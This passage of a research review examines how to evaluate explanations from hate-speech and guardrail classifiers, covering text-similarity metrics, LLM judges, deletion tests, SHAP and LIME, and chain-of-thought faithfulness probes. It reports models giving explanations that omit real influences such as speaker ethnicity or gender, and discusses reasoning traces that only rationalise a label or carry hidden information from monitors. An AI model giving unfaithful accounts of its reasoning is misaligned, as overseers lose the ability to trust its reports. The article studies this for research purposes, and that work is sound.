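Free text is harder to compare because a good explanation can take many forms. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of the explanation's words also appear in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If the four proportions are p₁ to p₄, the score is

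BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where b is 1 unless the explanation is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. Suppose the reference for the Android post is "Explanation: it contains the following implied statement: Android people are inferior." Now suppose a model writes the same sentence with "phones" instead of "people". It has misunderstood the post, but it matches 10 of 11 single words, 8 of 10 pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 5 of 8 runs of four. Its BLEU score is 0.74 out of 1. Another model writes, "The post uses slang for a low-status person to insult someone." This is a better explanation than the reference, but the only word they share is "the", so its score is 0.

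Other metrics allow for differences in wording. METEOR can match synonyms and different forms of a word. BERTScore uses a language model to convert each word, in context, into a list of numbers, then pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text.

The metrics gave widely different scores in the expert survey. When FLAN-Alpaca received only instructions, its explanations scored above 70% for similarity to the references on BERTScore, below 20% on METEOR and below 3% on BLEU. BERTScore tended to be higher than the participants' ratings, while the other metrics tended to be lower.

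Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the models by each metric and used Spearman's correlation to compare these rankings with the participants' rankings. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Metric | What it mainly compares | Implicit Hate Corpus | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Meanings of words in context | 0.80 | 0.91 |
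| METEOR | Words, including synonyms | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| chrF | Runs of characters | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE | Words and word sequences | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| BLEU | Runs of one to four words | 0.27 | 0.11 |

BERTScore ranked the models in nearly the same order as the participants did, although its scores were too high. It may help a developer choose between models, but a score of 0.7 does not mean that an explanation is 70% correct. Ranking models well also doesn't show that the metric can distinguish good explanations from bad ones by the same model. Since participants had compared the models' explanations with the references, even a perfect correlation with their judgements would show only that a metric can measure similarity to those references.

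When human evaluation is impossible, Di Bonaventura and colleagues recommend combining several metrics, with BERTScore as an upper bound and BLEU as a lower one. For FLAN-Alpaca, the lower bound is below 3% and the upper bound is above 70%, so the range is too wide to be much use.

Reference explanations also inherit mistakes from their datasets. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, found the post "hate white people" labelled non-hateful in the Implicit Hate Corpus. A model that correctly explained why the post was hateful would score badly against that label. Their score needs no reference explanation. It averages four checks: whether the explanation states a conclusion, whether it quotes words that affect the model's decision, whether it names a protected group, and whether those words and that group are consistent with the label.

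Hu and Lee then asked three people with experience of hate speech moderation to judge texts with explanations by GPT-4o. Where GPT-4o disagreed with the dataset, the judges sided with GPT-4o 74.8% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and with the dataset 77.3% of the time if it scored 0.5 or lower. High-scoring explanations may therefore help to find mistakes in a dataset. But the judges had seen GPT-4o's label and explanation, so a well-argued explanation may also have changed their minds. Huang and colleagues found that crowd workers' opinions of disputed tweets moved towards whichever explanation they had read.

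### A second model as the judge

When Nghiem and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check SMARTER's explanations, 96.4% to 99.6% supported their labels, depending on the model and dataset. One of the researchers independently judged 150 of the outputs and agreed with GPT-4o-mini almost every time.

GPT-4o-mini seems to have done this task well, but the task was narrow, because the prompt included the label and the explanation but not the post. An explanation could pass even if it quoted words that weren't in the post or supported a wrong label. The main SMARTER models had macro-F1 scores of only 0.59 to 0.69, so they mislabelled many posts. Fewer than 4% of the explanations failed to support their labels, so most of the wrong labels must have come with a supporting explanation.

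A judge can also compare an explanation with a human reference. *ExPO-HM* (2025), a study of hateful memes, uses GPT-4o mini to rate this match from 0 to 10, with 9 or 10 for an explanation that captures all the key points. This should penalize paraphrases less than BLEU does, but a poor reference would still make the scores misleading.

Whether models can replace human judges is less clear when the question is harder. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reviews research on judging replies to hate speech and finds mixed evidence. In one study, a model ranked the systems that wrote the replies much as people did, but it could still have disagreed with them about individual replies. In law, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) compares models' judgments of explanations of human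 rights cases with an expert's. Most models reached only fair agreement with the expert, and that estimate is unreliable because it rests on 30 documents. The models also often disagreed with one another about the same document.

### Why the results differ

The age of the models can't fully explain why the expert survey and the DetoxLLM ratings differ, because the best version of DetoxLLM and one of the survey's models both started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Training probably mattered more. DetoxLLM learned from explanations by ChatGPT, whereas the survey mixed outputs from fine-tuned models with outputs from models that were only prompted. Within the survey, Llama 2 received the highest ratings after fine-tuning with background facts. That may be partly because fine-tuning taught it to write like the references, which participants were comparing it with.

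The raters also had different expectations. The survey's participants were AI researchers who had just said how useful explanations should be, and many had set a high standard. DetoxLLM's two raters graded each explanation against written criteria, and GPT-4o-mini only chose one of four verdicts on whether an explanation matched its label.

Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from asking evaluators different questions, so all of their judgments could be reasonable. Suppose a model labels the Android post toxic because it "insults people who own Android phones". A rater who doesn't know the slang might give this explanation an A for relevance. GPT-4o-mini would probably judge that it supports the label. A participant in the survey would say that it does not mean the same as "Android people are inferior", and might trust the system less after noticing the mistake.

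### What plausibility can and cannot show

Of these measures, only Hu and Lee's check on quoted words examines how the model chose its label. Muscato and colleagues ask annotators to rate faithfulness from 1 to 5, as well as plausibility, but the annotators see only the text, the highlighted words and the label. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't judge faithfulness from that, so the faithfulness ratings can record only the annotators' impressions.

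Plausibility could still be indirect evidence if faithful explanations were more likely to be plausible than unfaithful ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of faithful after a plausible explanation = odds before × P(plausible | faithful) / P(plausible | unfaithful)

If the last two probabilities are equal, a plausible explanation leaves the odds unchanged. For LLMs they may well be close, because a model can write a convincing case for whichever label it receives, as GPT-3 did in Wang and colleagues' study. Training a model to write convincing explanations makes an unfaithful one more likely to be plausible. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. For example, if a model labelled the Android post toxic merely because it contains "people like you", the true reason would look like a poor one.

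One reply is that many readers don't need to know how the model chose its label. Di Bonaventura and colleagues note that abusive language often depends on slang and context, so an explanation can help people understand the text itself. This was part of why their participants preferred human reasoning. If a moderator wants to know what "Android people" means, a correct definition is just as useful even if the model chose its label for another reason.

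This is a good argument for correct explanations, but a plausible explanation may not be correct. The moderator who most needs the definition is the least able to notice that it is wrong, so someone who knows the slang has to check it. A developer deciding whether to let the classifier remove posts automatically also needs to know how it will treat future posts. Even a correct definition of "Android people" would not tell them whether the classifier will also remove "I've always been an Android person".

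## Faithfulness tested by changing the text

A reader can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful, so researchers test faithfulness by experiment. If an explanation gives the true basis for a label, changing that basis should change the label, or at least its probability. Suppose a model labels the Android post toxic and cites the words "Android people". A researcher can delete those words, run the model again and see whether the label changes.

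### Four kinds of edit

Researchers mainly edit posts in four ways.

| Test | The edit | Expected result if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The researcher deletes or masks the words that the explanation cites | The label changes or becomes less probable |
| Sufficiency | The researcher keeps the cited words and deletes everything else | The label stays about as probable as before |
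| Redaction | The model blanks out the words it considers decisive | The model gives the blanked-out post a different label |
| Counterfactual rewriting | The model rewrites the post so that its own label would change, altering as little as possible | The model gives the rewritten post a different label |

In redaction and counterfactual rewriting, the edited post is the explanation. The researcher gives this post to the model in a new session that doesn't include the model's earlier answers.

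Removal and sufficiency tests usually compare probabilities. Let f(x) be the probability of the original label for post x, and let E be the cited words. Then:

removal effect = f(x) − f(x without E)

sufficiency gap = f(x) − f(E alone)

If the cited words fully account for the label, the removal effect should be large and the sufficiency gap close to zero.

In this invented example, a model labels the sentence "This patch is late again and you brainless clowns keep defending it" toxic and cites "brainless clowns". A researcher then tries three edited versions.

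| Text given to the model | Probability of "toxic" | Drop from the full post |
|---|---|---|
| The full post | 0.92 | |
| Without the cited words: "This patch is late again and you keep defending it" | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Only the cited words: "brainless clowns" | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Without two random words: "This patch is again and you brainless clowns defending it" | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Deleting the insult lowers the probability of "toxic" by 0.57, enough to change the label. Deleting two random words lowers it by only 0.02, so the other 0.55 is specific to the cited words and doesn't come from shortening the post. A real test would average over many random deletions. The insult alone scores 0.88, so it is nearly enough by itself to produce the original score. These results support the explanation.

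Other results would have supported the explanation less. If random deletions had lowered the probability to 0.45, most of the 0.57 drop could have come from damage to the text. If "brainless clowns" alone had scored 0.20, the model would also have relied on context that the explanation left out. A small change after a deletion is harder to interpret. If the post also called its readers idiots, either insult alone might be enough for a "toxic" label, and deleting one would change little even though the model used both.

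Even perfect scores show only that the cited words mattered, not that the explanation interprets them correctly.

### ARBITER's evidence phrases

Islam and colleagues ran a removal test on ARBITER, their guardrail model, which lists exact phrases from a prompt as evidence that the prompt is unsafe. They used only unsafe prompts that ARBITER had labelled correctly. They deleted the first phrase, then the first two, the first three and finally all of them, and ran the model again each time. They tested three versions of ARBITER this way, each on three datasets.

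Deleting all the phrases lowered the average probability of "unsafe" from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the version and the dataset. Islam and colleagues also averaged the drops over the four stages of deletion. For the version trained and tested on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, the drops were 0.458, 0.711, 0.783 and 0.808, which average 0.690. The mean over all nine combinations of version and dataset was 0.531.

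ARBITER's labels clearly depend on the text in these phrases, but Islam and colleagues report no random deletions for comparison and no sufficiency test. An evidence phrase can also make up much of a prompt. If the evidence in "Write a joke that makes Android people feel like trash" is everything after "that", deletion leaves "Write a joke that", which any working classifier should label safe, whatever it relied on before. ARBITER also writes new reasoning for each shortened prompt, so the test doesn't show whether the phrases affect the label directly or through the reasoning. Distinguishing the two would require editing the reasoning trace itself.

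### SHAP, LIME and the words a model lists

Instead of asking a model which words mattered, a researcher can calculate it. LIME, a popular method, makes many copies of a post with random words missing and records the classifier's probability for each copy. It then fits a simple equation:

probability ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ is the word's estimated importance. Copies closer to the original post count more in the fit.

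SHAP, another popular method, divides a prediction among the words. It estimates how much each word raises the probability, on average, when added to different combinations of the others. In the invented example, the post scores 0.35 without the insult and 0.92 with it. Suppose it scores 0.75 with only "brainless" restored and 0.60 with only "clowns". "Brainless" then adds 0.40 if restored first and 0.32 if restored second, an average of 0.36. "Clowns" adds 0.25 or 0.17, an average of 0.21. The two averages add up to 0.57, the full difference between the scores with and without the insult.

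Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, compared the words these methods select with words that LLMs listed themselves. They used 7,000 Instagram comments in Portuguese, half of them offensive. Their four classifiers were Random Forest and XGBoost, which each combine many small decision trees, and the LLMs Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). They then deleted the selected words and measured how far each classifier's F1 score fell, in points of 0.01.

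| Classifier | F1 before deletion | How the words were chosen | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 0.79 | SHAP | 39 points |
| | | LIME | 28 points |
| | | Human highlights | 25 points |
| | | At random | 19 points |
| XGBoost | 0.79 | SHAP | 37 points |
| | | LIME | 28 points |
| | | Human highlights | 27 points |
| | | At random | 18 points |
| Llama 3 | 0.82 | Listed by Llama 3 | 20 to 21 points |
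| Gemma 3 | 0.87 | Listed by Gemma 3 | 22 to 23 points |

Carvalho and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME were more faithful than the LLMs' explanations. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the methods explained different models, with SHAP and LIME applied only to the tree classifiers and the LLMs' lists only to the LLMs. They also did not delete random words from the LLMs' inputs. An LLM may cope better with missing words than a tree classifier, so a fall of 21 points could be a strong result for Llama 3.

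The comparison within Random Forest is fairer. Deleting up to seven words chosen by LIME lowered F1 by 28 points, while deleting up to seven random words lowered it by 19, so LIME had found words that mattered to this classifier. SHAP's 39-point drop is less convincing because SHAP selected about 12 words per comment on average for Random Forest, and the comments average only 12 to 15 words. When too few words remained, Carvalho and colleagues automatically counted the comment as not offensive, which lowers F1 regardless of what the classifier would have predicted. For XGBoost, though, SHAP selected only about four words on average, and deleting them still lowered F1 by 37 points.

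Deleting the human highlights lowered the tree classifiers' scores by 25 and 27 points, although the annotators were marking what made a comment offensive and knew nothing about these classifiers. Highlights can therefore do well on a removal test simply because they pick out the offensive words. ARBITER might have passed its test partly for this reason, since it learned its evidence phrases from annotations of what makes a prompt unsafe.

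### Broken sentences and human highlights

Deletion can also produce text that nobody would write. Without "Android people", the Android post becomes "I don't want to talk to like you". Few sentences in a model's training data look like this, so its probability may change because the text is strange. Random deletions control for some of this, but a random word is often one like "again", which can be removed without making the sentence much stranger. Deleting words with a similar role in the sentence would be a fairer control.

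*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces words instead of deleting them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes fluent replacements and leaves the rest of the post unchanged. Half of the replacements are meant to keep the classifier's label and half to change it. The method then fits an equation as LIME does, using 20 versions of each post.

Replacing words also causes problems, because the new words have meanings of their own. If "Android people" becomes "busy people", a lower probability may come from removing the slang or from the polite excuse that "busy" suggests. Averaging over several replacements should help. The model making the replacements may also refuse to write toxic text. A rival method, in which an LLM paraphrases the whole post, failed on 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because of safety filters.

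Mihaila and colleagues tested their method, LIME-LLM, on 50 HateXplain posts, using a classifier built on BERT, an older Google language model. They measured how well each method's importance scores ranked the words humans had highlighted above the other words, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. LIME scored 0.34 and LIME-LLM scored 0.63.

They present this as better fidelity to the classifier, but agreement with human highlights measures plausibility. The Portuguese study shows how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. For XGBoost, the words LIME chose had an average overlap of 0.40 with the human highlights, compared with 0.12 for SHAP, yet deleting SHAP's words did more damage to the classifier's predictions.

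### Edits that the model makes

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested removal, redaction and counterfactual rewriting together in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They used two sizes of Tulu-2, a chatbot built on Llama 2. None of their tasks involved toxicity. In one task, the model classified a tweet's sentiment as positive or negative, then had to explain its answer by naming, blanking out or changing a single word.

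| Share of explanations whose edit changed the label | Smaller model, before training | Smaller model, after training | Larger model, before training | Larger model, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the named word | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redaction | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual rewriting | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The untrained models' low scores should be judged against a realistic maximum nearer 34% than 100%, though 12% is still poor. To create training data, Doi and colleagues masked each word of a tweet in turn and found the one that most affected the model's probability. Masking even that word changed the smaller model's label in only 34.2% of 1,000 sampled tweets, so in most tweets probably no single word would have passed the removal test.

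Doi and colleagues then trained the models to give these influential words as their explanations. Unlike SMARTER's training data, these explanations contain information about what the model's own label depends on. Most scores rose, and training on one form of explanation often improved the others. But on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the larger model's score for counterfactual rewriting fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

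Models pass this test more easily when they change more of the text, but such rewrites may explain little. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that leading models nearly always change their own label when they can rewrite a text freely, but alter far more than necessary. When the prompt asks for the smallest possible change, most rewrites fail to change the label. A model could pass by turning the Android post into "It was lovely talking to you" without showing which part of the original made it toxic.

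In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested three small models on food-recall notices and excerpts from film reviews. The phrases the models picked out tended to match human highlights but did not fully reflect the models' decisions. Rewrites meant to change the label could be faithful, provided that someone ran the model on each one to check that the label changed. That check takes one more run of the model, so a moderation system could do it before showing the rewrite to anyone.

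Doi and colleagues describe their measure as a self-consistency check and say that no truly faithful explanations are available for comparison. This limitation is most serious when the model makes the edit. A model that has learned what toxic posts look like can write a harmless version of one and label it "not toxic" without any access to how it reached its original label, and a person who had never used the model could do the same. A failed test is more informative, because a model that offers a rewrite as one it would label differently, and then gives it the same label, has made a false prediction about itself.

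The objection only partly applies to a removal test, because the researcher edits the text and observes the model's response. The test still records only behaviour, and different computations can produce the same behaviour. Tests on a model's mistakes would be more demanding. Suppose a model wrongly labels "I've always been an Android person" toxic and cites "Android", and the label changes when a researcher replaces that word with "iPhone". The explanation has then identified a cause that a general knowledge of toxicity would not suggest. Islam and colleagues and Mihaila and colleagues tested only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so neither study included such cases.

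### Meanings that no single word carries

Checking the cited words is a poor way to test an explanation when the toxicity is implied. In "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the hostile suggestion depends on "lower our standards" and "women" together. Deleting either makes the sentence harmless, and neither is toxic alone. An explanation that cites only "women" therefore passes the removal test but fails the sufficiency test. SHAP would divide the credit between the two expressions, which obscures that the hostility depends on their combination. Rewriting the sentence can be a better test. Changing "women" to "staff" removes the implied claim about women and keeps the sentence natural.

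A researcher can also leave the post alone and contradict the explanation. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, call the result a contrary-hint score. An earlier version of the work, *FaithLM* (2024), gives the calculation. If E is now the whole explanation and ¬E a statement with the opposite meaning, then:

score = f(x) − f(x given ¬E)

In its main example, the researchers ask a model whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers no, because similar poles repel. A second model generates the opposite statement, that similar poles attract, and the researchers put this before the question. The first model now answers yes, so the explanation counts as faithful.

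For the sentence about hiring, the contrary statement might be "This sentence does not suggest that women are less qualified." For the Android post, it might be "Android is not slang for a person of low status here." The method can therefore test an explanation's definition of a slang term, even though that definition appears nowhere in the post.

However, the model may change its label just because of the new information in the prompt. Suppose it had not learned the slang and labelled the Android post toxic because of "people like you". If the prompt then states that "Android people" is a friendly nickname, the model may switch to "not toxic". The explanation would get a high score for citing a fact that the model had not used. Chuang and colleagues support the score with a theoretical analysis, but a researcher would still want to test how the model responds to other reassuring statements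 that don't contradict the explanation.

FaithLM also rewrites explanations to raise their scores, for up to 20 rounds in the earlier version. This could favour explanations whose opposites are persuasive, whether or not the model relied on those explanations. The contrary statements also don't always contradict the original. When the researchers used two other models to check 100 of them, at most 86% on one dataset and 82% on another did. The earlier version reports results only for question answering and everyday reasoning, not toxicity. Mothilal and colleagues designed a method for toxicity that questions the model further about its stated reasons.

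### Causes that the explanation omits

All these tests start from what an explanation mentions, so an explanation can pass them and still leave out something that affected the label, such as who seemed to be speaking. To find an omission, a researcher has to change something the explanation doesn't mention.

Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) did the first half of such a test in *Who Speaks Matters*. They took 3,000 sentences from sites such as Reddit and 4chan and added signs of the speaker's ethnicity (African-American, British, Indian, Jamaican or Singaporean). In one version they put a phrase such as "The Jamaican person said" before the sentence, and in the other they had Llama-3-8B rewrite the sentence in a dialect. They counted how often the label switched between "hateful" and "not hateful".

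| Model | Labels changed by naming the ethnicity | Labels changed by dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% to 24.0% | 12.1% to 15.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.0% to 3.7% | 8.9% to 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.5% to 13.3% | 20.0% to 23.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.8% to 2.3% | 7.7% to 10.7% |

The ranges cover the five ethnicities. All four models are now old. The dialect figures probably overstate the effect of dialect, because the rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. One "British" version of a threat to shoot children threatens only a "bashing". In 372 cases the rewriting model refused, and its refusal replaced the sentence. Naming the ethnicity changes the sentence less, but it also turns it into a quotation, which might itself affect the label. Comparing ethnicities avoids this problem, since the added phrase is otherwise identical. Llama-3-8B changed 24.0% of its labels for African-American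 speakers and 12.4% for Singaporean ones, so ethnicity clearly affected its labels. For GPT-4-turbo, the largest difference between ethnicities was half a percentage point.

Malik and colleagues told the models to answer only "hateful" or "not hateful", so they had no explanations to examine. To show that an explanation is unfaithful, a researcher would need the model to explain each label. The researcher would then take the posts whose label changed when only the ethnicity changed, and check whether the explanations give ethnicity as a reason. Repeating the word "Jamaican" in a summary of the post would not count as giving a reason. The researcher would leave out posts whose labels stayed the same, because an explanation need not mention something that made no difference.

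*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a score of this kind for multiple-choice questions that come with a hint. The score is the share of explanations that cite the hint as a reason, counting only questions where the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. If adding an ethnicity changed 100 labels and five of the explanations cited the ethnicity as a reason, the equivalent score would be 5%.

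Another paper, *Walk the Talk?* (2025), describes an omission of this kind. On one question from a social bias test, the genders and social identities of the people in the question strongly affected GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never named either as an influence.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied the hate speech labels that a small model, Qwen3-4B, gave to 4,000 online comments mentioning race. They changed the race in each comment and measured how far the probability of the label moved. They also asked the model to pick five words from the comment to explain its label. Changing the race moved the probability by an average of 3.55 percentage points when those words included a racial term, and still moved it by 1.49 points when they did not. Selecting words by calculating the model's internal sensitivity to each one separated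 the cases much better, with average shifts of 5.02 points with a racial term and 0.09 without. The model did worst when asked directly whether a prediction relied on bias. It flagged only 86 predictions, and race had affected those less than the others. Most of these effects are too small to change a label, but they show that the words a model picks to explain its label can omit an influence that a calculation detects.

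Wang and Song (2026) compare full labels and written reasons in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They gave four recent LLMs 421 sentence templates, each filled in for seven groups, including women, trans people, Muslims and immigrants. All four were highly accurate overall, but one, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. It labelled "I really can't stand women like you" not hateful, calling it "personal dislike toward a specific individual". It labelled the same sentence with "trans people" in place of "women" as hate speech against a group. Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 templates, and its reasons showed a similar contrast in 22 of them.

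The reason Hy4 gave for the sentence about women can't be the whole explanation, because "like you" addresses an individual in both versions, and a rule that excused personal dislike would have excused both. Wang and Song treat the reasons only as the criteria the model states, not as faithful accounts of how it works. Hy4 may have interpreted one sentence as personal and the other as an attack on a group. Its reason would then be accurate but incomplete, because it would omit that the interpretation depended on which group the sentence named.

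Wang and Song also added a definition of hate speech to the prompt. The gap for women barely narrowed, even though the definition listed sex among the protected characteristics. The definition did not list immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught before. The reason it gave in these cases was that the definition did not include immigrants, which matches the change to the prompt.

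## Faithfulness tested on the model's written reasoning

Researchers have to test the reasoning trace itself to learn whether it helped produce the label or merely fits a label the model was already almost certain to give. Removing words from the post doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Four tests of a trace

One test is to train two copies of a model on the same posts, one to write a reasoning trace before the label and the other to give only the label. If both label equally well, the traces aren't needed for accuracy.

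A researcher can also resample the trace by having one model write several traces for the same post and comparing the labels that follow. If the label changes between traces, their content probably affects it.

Another method looks inside the model. At each token, an LLM computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from which it predicts the next token. A linear probe is a simple equation that predicts the label from these numbers:

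probability of "toxic" = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers at one token, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to labeled examples. If the probe predicts the label well from the first few tokens of a trace, the hidden states contained information about the label before the model finished reasoning.

A researcher can plant a hint in the prompt, such as "A senior moderator thinks this post is harmless." If the label changes to match, the researcher checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

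These tests detect different faults. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may be justifying an answer it had already reached, which hint tests can reveal. It may need the extra tokens to compute its answer even though the words don't describe that computation; researchers test for this by cutting or altering the trace. Or the exact wording may carry hidden information, in which case paraphrasing the trace should make the answers worse.

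### LeanGuard and training without traces

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) applied the first three tests to guardrail models. The training data, from GuardReasoner, contains 127,465 examples of chatbot traffic. Each example has a reasoning trace and labels for whether the user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot's reply is harmful and whether the chatbot refused. Na could therefore remove the traces and keep everything else the same. Na trained each version three times and averaged its F1 scores, given here out of 100, across public benchmarks for the three kinds of label.

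| Base model | Parameters | Trained with traces | Trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | | 82.90 |

For Llama, the difference of 0.07 is smaller than the variation between training runs. The traces made T5's results worse, but Na treats this only as supporting evidence because errors in the text that models of this type generate can lead to further errors.

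ModernBERT reads the whole input at once and outputs labels without generating any text. Na released the trained version as LeanGuard. It scored slightly higher than the published GuardReasoner models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (82.05 and 82.50), with about a hundredth of the computation. ModernBERT is a newer design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces. Na concludes that traces also bring no gain on a fixed base model at the 3-billion size, but the only evidence at that size is the comparison with LeanGuard.

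LeanGuard also did better when false alarms had to be rare. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, it caught 44.8% of harmful ones, while the model that wrote traces caught 10.1%. Na attributes this gap to the model's label probabilities clustering near 0 and 1 after a trace, which makes borderline cases hard to rank.

The Llama result shows that traces were unnecessary for accuracy on these tests, but the copy trained with traces may still rely on them. Removing them could lower that copy's accuracy even if a copy trained without them does equally well.

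Na therefore examined a model that writes traces. Generating several traces per input and taking the majority label changed the label on 5.08% of inputs. Labels could still vary a good deal between traces for some inputs. If the traces for one input in six split 70 to 30 between the two labels, and every other input always got the same label, a single run would differ from the majority only about 5% of the time.

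Na trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the label, then applied it to an early and a middle token of the trace. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 at both the early token and the end. Na concludes that the label is determined before the model writes the trace.

### Does the trace only justify the label?

Na's argument has five steps:

1. The model writes the trace from the input, so the trace contains no information about the correct label that the input lacks.
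2. The model has an implicit first-glance label, the one it would give if it had to answer at once.
3. Training rewards traces that agree with the label, so the final label nearly always matches the first-glance label.
4. Resampling and the probe confirm this, since the label changes on only about 5% of inputs.
5. The trace therefore justifies the first-glance label and corrects few errors.

The claim about information is sound, but Na acknowledges that it proves little, because a trace can still make the label easier to compute. For example, writing down 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282 adds no information to the question 47 × 36, but most people need those steps to reach 1,692. Similarly, a model may have learned that "Android" can be an insult and still fail to apply this when it has to label the post immediately. Writing the meaning down makes it available to every later token. Only experiments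 can show whether this happens, so the argument depends on the measurements.

The claim about training is weaker because GuardReasoner's training rewards traces that support the correct label. When the model's first-glance label is wrong, this training should push the trace away from it.

Resampling doesn't measure the first-glance label either, because every label it compares comes after a trace. Suppose a model would call the Android post harmless at first glance, but every trace it writes works out the slang and ends in "toxic". The label would be perfectly stable even though the trace decided it every time, because sound reasoning also gives stable answers. A more direct test would make the model answer before it writes a trace and compare that answer with its usual one.

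Even if traces changed only 5% of labels, they could fix a third of the errors if the first-glance label were wrong on 15% of inputs. The equal F1 scores for Llama are better evidence that traces don't help much.

The probe shows what a researcher can read from the hidden states, which may not be what the model uses. The states also contain information about the input, and harmful inputs in these tests are easy to recognise. Na found that a single weighted sum of ModernBERT's internal numbers ranks a harmful input above a harmless one about 93% of the time. The probe on the trace may therefore be detecting a harmful-sounding request rather than the model's decision. Testing it on inputs that the model labels wrongly would help to distinguish the two, because the correct label and the model's decision differ on those inputs. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a case where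 the model seems not to use the information a probe can read. On one reasoning model, probes had some success in predicting the final answer, but altering the hidden states based on those probes rarely changed the answer. The paper adds that its method of altering them may have been too weak.

Results for larger models are more mixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. They used probes, and also cut traces short and made the model answer immediately. A second model read the unfinished trace and reported which answer, if any, the trace had reached.

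On MMLU, which mostly tests recall of facts, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the written reasoning indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The average gap between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. A gap near zero suggests that the model is working out its answer as it writes. Linear probes performed near chance on these long traces, so Boppana and colleagues used a more complex probe that combines information from many tokens.

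This suggests that Na's conclusion is most likely to hold for easy decisions. Na also expects traces to help more when a policy has several steps or the model must look something up. The guardrails in Na's experiments were small models trained to imitate traces, and Na doesn't extend the claim to models that reason more extensively at inference time.

### Traces that contradict the label or the policy

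A model's trace sometimes conflicts with its label, which suggests that models don't always write traces to fit their labels. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of conflict. In under-enforcement, the trace identifies something harmful but the label is "safe". For example, a guardrail might write that a joke about "Android people" would demean them and then allow the request. In over-enforcement, the trace finds nothing wrong but the label is "unsafe".

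A trace can also agree with its label but still misapply the policy, for instance by citing a rule against threats when the text contains only an insult. Wang and colleagues therefore have an LLM judge score, from 1 to 10, how correctly the trace applies the policy and how well the label follows from the trace. Inputs with lower combined scores tended to have less accurate labels.

Wang and colleagues train their guardrail, ConsisGuard, on traces that DeepSeek-R1 writes after seeing the policy and the correct label. They keep only the traces that score well. A second stage of training adjusts some of the model's attention heads, which pass information between tokens. It targets the heads that matter most for writing the trace and those that matter most for choosing the label, so that the two groups relate to each other as they do in consistent examples.

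For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the full ConsisGuard method raised average F1 on user prompts from 69.94 to 81.58 and the consistency score from 8.02 to 9.39. Without the second stage, the scores were 81.10 and 9.11. The extra gain in consistency is hard to interpret because the same untrained model scores 8.02 in one of the paper's comparisons and 8.39 in another. A version trained with DPO, the method used in SMARTER, was more consistent than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36) but had a lower F1 (80.69 against 81.58).

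Contradictions between a model's trace and its label are more informative about faithfulness than agreement is. If the model argues in its trace that a request is harmful but labels it "safe", that argument did not determine the label. Agreement is weaker evidence because a model that chose its label first would also be expected to write a matching trace. Wang and colleagues found that partly different attention heads support writing the trace and choosing the label, so a model could learn to make the two match without using one to produce the other.

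### LR-GUARD and traces written on request

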